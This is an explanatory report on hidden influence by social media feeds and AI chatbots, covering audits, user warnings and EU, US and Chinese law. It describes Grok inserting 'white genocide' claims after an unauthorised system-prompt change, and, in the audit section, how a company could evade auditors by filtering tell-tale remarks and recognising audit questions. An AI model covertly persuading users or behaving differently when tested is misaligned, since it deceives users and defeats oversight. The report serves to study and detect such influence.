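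xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of the version that replies on X, at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. Whoever made it had got around the company's review process, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports, and xAI did not name the person.

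Grok's replies to users included the claim that it had been instructed to accept white genocide as real and to mention it even when answering unrelated questions. This matches its behaviour, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that such replies are unreliable because language models make things up. An auditor can use such a reply as a lead and check it against the system's behaviour.

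xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, adding checks so that employees could not change them without review, and promising a team to watch for problems around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see each announced change. It doesn't prove that Grok is running the published text, and it reveals nothing about a slant that comes from training.

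The incident was easy to detect because the instruction was clumsy and the replies were public. If Grok had raised the subject only when people asked about South Africa, in private conversations, the change might have gone unnoticed for much longer. A test through the API might have missed even the clumsy version, because the change was to the prompt used on X.

### Whether hidden persuasion can stay hidden

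Velez and colleagues, who ran the stealth chatbot experiment, argue that outside observers could detect covert persuasion because it must show up in what a chatbot says. That reason is close to true by definition, since a chatbot influences people mainly through its answers. But whether an auditor would find the persuasion depends on which answers the auditor sees.

Their own chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. If an ordinary chatbot would have raised it in 1%, then by the formula above an auditor could detect the difference with about 580 conversations from each version, a practical number. But those conversations would have to resemble ordinary use, and the auditor would have to know to look for basic income among hundreds of possible topics.

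Because the stealth chatbot argued against each person's existing view, an auditor who pooled all the answers might have found little slant. To detect this kind of persuasion, auditors need to tell the chatbot different political views from different test accounts. The researchers also used a second model to spot remarks about basic income that seemed forced, and removed them from the ends of replies before participants saw them. A company trying to avoid detection could do the same. It could also recognise an auditor's published questions and answer those carefully, so auditors should keep some of their questions secret.

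An auditor can detect an omission, such as a missing best argument against a toll, only by comparing the chatbot's answer with its earlier answers or with those of other chatbots.

Velez and colleagues point out that a company trying to push users generally to the left or right would have to alter answers on many topics, which gives auditors more chances to notice. Their claim is convincing for broad or crude efforts, but weaker for a narrow effort aimed at particular users. It is weaker still for feeds, where every post can be genuine and the influence comes from which posts are selected.

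### From content to opinions

Even a perfect record of what a system shows people does not measure what they come to believe. In the X experiment, the algorithmic feed made people's policy views more conservative, although most of its partisan posts were liberal. An auditor who had seen only those feeds might well have predicted the opposite. Comparing them with the chronological feed would have indicated the correct direction, but not the size of the shift.

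Large changes in content can also have no detectable effect on beliefs, as happened when Facebook and Instagram users saw far less content from untrustworthy sources. Velez and colleagues suggest that chatbot users who detect persuasion may be less persuaded by it, so the most obvious slant in an audit isn't necessarily the most influential.

If auditors keep the full text of every answer, researchers can use it to test how the answers affect people's opinions. For example, if a chatbot's answers about rent control have moved from 50% to 60% in favour, a researcher can show the old answers to one random group of people and the new answers to another, then ask both groups what they think of rent control.

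## Telling users and giving them control

Audits inform outsiders about a system, but a company can also inform its users directly and let them change the ranking or turn it off. If a notice makes users aware of an influence, the influence is no longer hidden, but it may still change their opinions.

### What users know about ranking

People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand ranking. In *Confident kids, cautious elders*, Chung (2026) asked 1,205 American adults to rate their understanding of social media algorithms, then measured their awareness of how platforms filter posts, use data and make automated decisions. Younger people rated their understanding much higher than older people did, but awareness was about the same at every age.

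The more platforms people used each day, the more they overestimated their understanding. Chung suggests they mistake familiarity for understanding, though a single survey can't show that heavy use causes overconfidence. In earlier research on young adults, Chung found that heavier social media users knew less about the platforms' algorithms.

To check whether a notice works, a company could therefore describe two posts and ask users which one the feed would rank higher, and why. Asking users if they understood the notice can't show whether it works.

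### Warnings about persuasive chatbots

Some warnings reduce a chatbot's influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which Americans gave their view on a political topic before and after talking with a chatbot instructed to change it. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that people can "prompt" language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

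Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference. Trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance.

The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. On average, warnings removed 2.06 points, while people who had no warning moved 8.42, so the reduction would be about a quarter rather than a half. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, and the 8.42 is very uncertain, so the evidence that warnings help is stronger than the evidence for how much they help.

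*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a campaign's position. One group saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. Another saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

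The label alone had no measurable effect, probably because at least 98% of every group already knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% falsely remembered one. Adding the instructions halved the shift in opinion, from 12.6 points out of 100 to 6.3. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs while keeping to the truth. The 2,144 participants were Americans who disagreed with most economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, one group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. A second group read the same claim along with true statements about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph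 of him with a leading politician from that party. A third group read only that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts.

| Notice | Experiment | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% |
| AI can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | About 46% |
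| AI may be biased, with no side named | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
| Training data favour the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% |

Two of these notices warned of bias without naming a side, but only one worked. That one warned that a person might have instructed the AI to manipulate its users, while the other described a flaw that the AI's makers were trying to fix. People may resist bias more when they suspect it is deliberate, although they also resisted apparently accidental bias when it favoured the other party. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also used different topics and chatbots.

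### Why warnings about writing suggestions failed

Warning writers that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions. This may be because the assistant suggests the next phrase of the user's own essay, so the user has no one to argue with. People can argue with a chatbot, and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, participants wrote more and argued back more after the strongest warning.

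The wording of the warnings may also matter. The writers were told that the assistant was biased, whereas the more successful chatbot warnings described an intention to persuade or a bias towards the other party. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the same warning to users of both kinds of system.

A chatbot's political bias may influence people even when they notice it. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people talked with a politically biased chatbot while deciding how to divide a budget among public services. Recognising the bias did not cancel its effect, although people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

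### Choosing a chronological feed

Many people say they prefer a chronological feed, but fewer seem to use one. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% prefer algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll, adds that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%.

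Only 24% of participants in the 2023 experiment on X were using the chronological feed when they joined the experiment. In the newer poll, 46% of the heaviest users who chose one of the two feeds chose the chronological one. The gap is wide, but the comparison is rough because the poll covered social media in general and came three years later.

The default may explain part of the gap, since X gave people the algorithmic feed unless they changed it. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that many users do not know about the controls they have. People may also want the option without wanting to use it. In another YouGov poll, 76% called chronological display a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic display, so at least 24% approved of both.

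Australia's plan to make chronological feeds the default could help show how much the default matters. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) suggests the plan may serve as a trial for other countries. If most Australians keep the new default, habit probably explains much of the behaviour on X, but if they switch back, they probably like the algorithm more than the polls suggest.

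A chronological feed is easier to understand, which some users value. In interviews for *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), 8 of 11 participants liked the network's mostly chronological order because it was transparent. One missed having the most relevant posts moved to the top.

A simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) predicts that users who switch to a chronological feed would repost less on average, but spread their reposts more evenly among the accounts they already follow. A company that earns money from engagement therefore has a reason to make the chronological option hard to find.

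### Adjusting the ranking or choosing another

Some systems let users adjust a ranking through filters, feedback on individual posts or written instructions. It is unclear how many people use these controls. Zhou and colleagues point out that they take effort to set up and need further changes as a person's interests change, so they are poorly suited to people who open a feed for entertainment. Tools that rearrange a feed after it reaches the user can only work with posts the platform has already selected.

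Another option is to let outsiders build rankings. Bluesky, a social network with over 45 million users, introduced this in 2023 and now has more than 100,000 custom feeds. Some cover a hobby or profession, and most just collect posts containing certain keywords.

The number of custom feeds is a poor measure of how many people use them. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of posts about academic papers that averaged 1,029 users a day in the period up to September 2025. Of the 24 feed creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed, only three ran feeds with more than 10,000 likes, which is equivalent to about 0.02% of Bluesky's users. Likes undercount readers, but most custom feeds probably have small audiences.

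Custom feeds let users choose who ranks the posts they see, and a feed's name often tells them what it is for. Supporters hope that a civil rights group or a trusted newspaper could offer a ranking based on its own values. But the people who create these feeds can also influence readers without telling them. Even well-meaning creators would struggle to measure their feeds' effects, because most are unpaid hobbyists who get little feedback and lack detailed data on what readers do. A company that runs a platform can at least survey its users and run a trial.

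### Explaining why a post appears

A notice beside a post can explain why the post is there, but it has to be specific to help. In the worked example of ranking, the jab at a politician scored 0.43, of which 0.40 came from the predicted chance of a reply. "Suggested for you" would hide this, while "Shown mainly because you may reply to it" would give the user a reason to be wary.

Such notices may change what people think of a post more than what they do with it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises research in which disclosure changed people's judgements of AI-generated content more readily than their choices about what to read or share. In one cited study, labels on synthetic social media posts changed beliefs about AI's involvement but had little effect on engagement. Those labels were about how a post was made, so a notice about ranking might work differently.

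A notice on a post also can't tell the user what the feed left out.

### What remains after a user switches or reads a notice

Switching off an algorithm may not undo its effects, since users may keep following accounts it led them to, as they did on X. A more useful control would list the accounts a user found through recommendations and let the user unfollow them all at once. That would change the feed, but it might not reverse any change in the user's opinions.

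An influence can also persist after it is disclosed. In the British experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions to persuade them still moved 6.3 points towards its position. Disclosure could have less effect in ordinary use, since people may stop paying attention to a notice they see often, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn. It could also have more effect, because people outside a paid study could end the conversation as soon as they read the notice.

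Warnings that make a chatbot less persuasive can also leave people with less accurate beliefs. This happened in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, where the chatbot was correcting mistaken beliefs. Among people who firmly held a misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. Politicians could take advantage of this effect by calling a chatbot biased whenever it contradicts them. A warning should therefore describe something true and specific about the system, and a company should test whether the warning also makes users reject accurate answers.

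Disclosure also depends on the honesty and knowledge of whoever writes it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit, because an operator could misreport its instructions. An audit of those instructions would still not reveal a side effect that the operator has never measured.

### Whether informed choice makes influence legitimate

Some people think informed choice is enough. A person who buys a partisan newspaper knows it will try to influence her, and few would say the newspaper wrongs her if it succeeds. Similarly, they argue, adults who understand a feed and can easily leave it should be free to let it influence them, and overriding their choice would be paternalistic. Chanel Contos, who campaigned for opt-in algorithms in Australia, told Channel 4 News in *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) that letting people opt in would return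 autonomy to individuals.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr give this view some support when they write that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed. If they are right, the 6.3 points that remained after disclosure may be ordinary persuasion. Philosophers who think manipulation can be open would disagree.

A practical objection is that people rarely choose a feed the way they choose a newspaper. Most users start with a default, and many overestimate how well they understand it. They may also prefer it partly because they have been using it. Sky TG24 suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it, but the poll is equally consistent with people using social media more because they already liked the algorithm. A company could test this by randomly assigning new users to one feed or the other and asking them after six months which they prefer.

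A user's consent also doesn't cover a feed's effects on other people. Someone who chooses a chronological feed will still see posts that politicians write to suit ranked feeds, and will still live under the government that other users help elect.

Informed choice is most convincing when a user picks a feed with a stated aim, such as one run by a political party, and can leave without losing much. It is much less convincing for a default feed whose effects nobody has measured, because neither the user nor the company knows what the user is agreeing to.

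## Judging a system against the law

Two European Union laws apply most directly to hidden influence. The AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes online platforms disclose how they rank posts, and makes the largest ones look for harmful effects and reduce them. The United States has no general equivalent to either law, and its constitution protects many of a company's choices about what to show.

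### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a system only if four conditions hold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that month, explain how the Commission interprets each condition, but they do not bind the courts.

The first condition is that someone sells, releases or uses an AI system in the EU. The Act's definition of AI covers software that infers from data what to recommend, so it includes most ranked feeds but probably not plain chronological ones.

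The second is that the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament sought to add the other two. In the guidelines, subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice and "misdirection", which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses, and can count even if the person notices them. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

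A system can violate the ban even if nobody intended it to manipulate people. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn approval in training, and cite the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues on manipulation without harmful intent. They exempt "merely incidental" manipulation, but only if the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It also matters under the guidelines whether the provider could have foreseen the harm, so a company can't escape the ban by never measuring its system's effects.

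The third condition is that the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The guidelines also cover impairment of people's ability to form opinions and beliefs, but the Article still requires a decision. Someone who becomes more hostile to the other party has not made a decision until they do something such as vote differently. The shift of 0.12 SD on X would be weak evidence for this condition, because an average shift does not show that the feed impaired anyone's ability to decide.

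### Why a shift in opinion may fall outside the ban

The fourth condition is that the distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes such harms as "in particular" serious effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests. The guidelines list the same kinds of harm, and mention wider harms to society mainly as something that may accompany them. They also say that the effects on individuals must always be significant, and that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

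Suppose a secretly biased ranking persuades 50,000 people to vote for a different candidate. None of them becomes ill or poorer as a result. The ranking may have decided the election, but it is hard to name a harm of the listed kinds.

A prosecutor could reply that "in particular" leaves room for other harms. The Article covers harm to groups and to people who never used the system, and the guidelines tell authorities to consider scale and indirect effects on society. One of their examples, under a related ban on exploiting vulnerable people, is a chatbot whose misinformation leads to polarization and possibly violence. *Regulating the Unseen*, a legal scholar's article on disinformation, calls the notion of significant harm ambiguous (Denemark, 2025). The narrow reading still seems more likely to prevail for an ordinary shift in policy views, though a system that stirred up violence would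 be much easier to prosecute.

EU consumer law has no such threshold, and the EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead people, depending on how a company presents it. But that law protects people's decisions as consumers, not as voters.

The AI Act deals with elections more directly in its list of high-risk systems, which includes systems intended to influence how people vote. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties depend on what a system is intended for, so they don't cover a feed that changes votes as a by-product.

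The same regulation, in force since July 2026, added two bans on AI-generated sexual material but left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. It also made the AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole enforcer of the Act for AI built into very large platforms and search engines. The office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. For these services, officials are to start with the risk assessments that the DSA requires. They need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other, so a damaging trial result in a DSA file might be unusable in an AI Act case.

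As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a) for influencing political opinions. The main European cases about feeds rely on the DSA.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's duties depend on the type and size of the service. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
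| 25 | Not to deceive or manipulate users through the design of the interface | Online platforms, except small companies |
| 27 | To state the main ranking criteria and the reasons for their relative importance | Online platforms, except small companies |
| 34 and 35 | To assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to public debate and elections | Very large platforms and search engines |
| 37 | To pay for a yearly independent audit | Very large platforms and search engines |
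| 38 | To offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling | Very large platforms and search engines |
| 40 | To give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks | Very large platforms and search engines |

Article 25 has one advantage over the AI Act's ban, which is that it requires no proof of significant harm. But it applies to features of the interface, such as a cancel button that is hard to find, and it is unclear whether the order of posts counts as one.

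A platform can comply with Article 27 by stating that predicted replies matter most in its ranking and explaining why. It does not have to publish the weights or say how the ranking affects people's opinions.

Either a chronological feed or a list of the country's most popular posts, the same for everyone, would satisfy Article 38. Facebook and Instagram had returned users to the profiled feed after they chose the one without profiling. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to keep it in place.

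Article 34 comes closest to regulating hidden influence itself. It requires a company to assess its risks every year, and before releasing any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The company must consider how its recommender contributes to "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on public debate and elections, even if nobody intended them. The law sets no numerical limit and does not require a randomised trial, but a company with an effects statement and trial results would have much stronger evidence that it had assessed its risks carefully than one that had only described its safeguards.

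Article 40 lets researchers obtain records of what users saw, but it doesn't let them make a company assign users to different feeds at random. For random assignment, they still need the company's cooperation or a design like the X experiment's.

The risk duties now also apply to ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, with until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They may therefore not cover a political answer that ChatGPT gives without searching the web, though a user may barely notice whether it searched.

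### Cases against X, Meta and TikTok

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA. It fined X €120 million because X's blue checkmark misled users about whether an account was verified, its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. These violations had little to do with ranking. In January 2026, the Commission widened a separate investigation into X's recommender to include the switch to a system based on Grok.

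In April 2024, the Commission opened a case against Meta, partly over its policy of demoting political posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission suspected that Meta had not properly disclosed the policy or assessed its effect on elections. A company can therefore face scrutiny for showing people less political content as well as for showing them more. A July 2026 finding against Meta concerned addictive design, including personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

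TikTok has faced the most detailed findings on ranking. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that the "For You" feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok disputes the findings, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Bot Mutiny, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026).

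Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission faults TikTok for assessing this risk inadequately and for doing too little to reduce it. Isola thinks the findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. Poor assessment is easier to prove than harm, because the Commission need not show that the feed made a particular person ill. The same approach could work for political effects, because a platform that had never tested whether its feed polarizes people would struggle to show that it had assessed the risk properly.

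So far, the findings about TikTok's recommender concern health and the protection of minors. The Commission also opened a case in December 2024 about TikTok's handling of election risks, after Romania's top court annulled a presidential vote. Political harm is harder to establish because people disagree about which changes in opinion are harmful, and a company could cite the Facebook and Instagram trials that found no effect.

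### What American law protects

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained that a platform exercises free speech, much as a newspaper editor does, when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own content rules. A state may not override those choices merely to get a better balance of views.

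The majority left open whether this protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, suggested that an algorithm that only shows people what it predicts they will like might be different. Oddly, an owner who deliberately favours one party may then have a stronger claim to protection than a company whose feed polarizes people by accident.

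In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal court in New York dismissed a case brought by pro-democracy writers who alleged that the Chinese search engine Baidu had deliberately left their work out of its American results. The court treated the selection as a protected editorial judgement.

Consumer protection law offers a narrower remedy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice of product. A search company that promised never to favour a candidate and then favoured one might be liable, but the promise may need to be specific. A federal appeals court held in *Prager University v. Google* (2020) that YouTube's statements about its commitment to free expression were opinions, and so could not be false advertising.

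This gives companies a reason to stay vague. A published promise to keep shifts in opinion below 0.05 SD is specific enough to be legally risky, while a slogan about openness is not. A regulator that wanted companies to publish effects statements might have to offer some protection to those that report a breach promptly.

The federal government has more freedom when it is the customer. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The order doesn't apply to feeds or chatbots that the public uses.

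### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China has had rules specifically for recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Some resemble Europe's. Providers must explain the basic principles of their recommenders, let users switch off personalised recommendations, and avoid designs that cause addiction. The rules also forbid companies to manipulate trending lists to influence public opinion, but require them to influence it in the direction the state prefers by promoting "mainstream values", spreading "positive energy", and showing approved material in prominent places such as home pages and trending lists. Services able to sway public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities.

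### The four test cases

The table applies EU and US law to the four invented systems, assuming that the search engine and both feeds are very large and operate in the EU and the US. The verdicts are predictions, because courts have settled few of these questions.

| Case | AI Act ban | Digital Services Act | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted search engine | Probably not banned | Must assess and reduce the risk to elections | Probably protected, unless it promised neutrality |
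| Engagement ranker | Probably not banned | Must disclose ranking criteria, assess foreseeable effects and offer an unprofiled feed | No general duty; protection unsettled |
| Calming feed | Almost certainly not banned | Secrecy probably breaches the duty to disclose | Probably protected |
| Campaigning chatbot | Probably not banned | Mostly outside, unless part of a designated service | Probably protected, unless the operator calls it impartial |

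The AI Act's ban probably covers none of the four, mainly because each is unlikely to meet its harm threshold. The tilted search engine comes closest, because its owners exploit users' trust to change votes. From December 2027 it would probably count as high-risk under the Act. Articles 25 and 27 of the DSA don't apply to it, since they cover platforms but not search engines. The owners would have to report the risk to elections, and an honest report would reveal that they had created it on purpose.

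European and American law differ most in how they treat the engagement ranker. A company in the EU must look for foreseeable damage to public debate even if it intended none, while a company in the US generally doesn't have to.

The calming feed closely resembles an example in the guidelines, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Under the guidelines, the chatbot falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to do significant harm. The feed's secrecy would still be a problem under the DSA. If insults strongly affect a post's rank, the company has to say so in its terms, and it may also have to tell people when it demotes their posts for breaking its rules.

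The campaigning chatbot fits the guidelines' description of manipulation fairly well. Under the guidelines, persuasion differs from manipulation in being open about a system's objectives, and this operator hides them. But a driver who comes to support a road toll has suffered no significant harm. The AI Act also requires the operator to tell users they are talking to an AI, but a label of that kind had no measurable effect in the British experiment. If the toll went to a referendum, the chatbot could become a high-risk system, and EU rules on political advertising might require a label naming its sponsor.

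### Whether such rules protect users or steer them

Supporters of the European rules can point out that most of the rules don't prescribe opinions. They give users an alternative feed and researchers a way to check the default one. Critics object to how the duty to reduce risks works in practice. A July 2025 report by the staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, which has a Republican majority, argued that the DSA pushes companies to suppress lawful political speech, including that of Americans. The Commission denies that the law requires this.

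The critics have a point about Article 34, because the law does not define a negative effect on public debate. A company facing a large fine may guess which political posts officials dislike and demote them without being asked. The Commission's case about Meta's demotion of politics is some evidence against this fear, since the Commission is questioning Meta for showing too little political content. The case also shows how much officials' judgement matters.

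The American executive order has a similar weakness. It requires neutrality, but names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour, without naming an equivalent on the right. The order covers only government purchases, but it could also affect other customers, because a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain two.

*Moody* limits the American government's power to steer feeds but leaves platform owners free to do so. This is reasonable for anyone who thinks a government controlling every platform is more dangerous than several owners with different politics. The argument is weaker where one company dominates, as in search.

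Under China's rules, people can turn off personalisation, but this does not protect them from the state, because the unpersonalised page can be full of approved material. A rule's effect on autonomy depends more on who decides what counts as a good result than on whether it provides such a switch. Duties to disclose a ranking, measure its effects or offer an alternative give officials less room to favour their own views than duties to promote or reduce particular content. Even a duty to measure could be biased if the regulator objected only to shifts in one direction, which is another reason to limit shifts in both directions, as the draft effects statement does.
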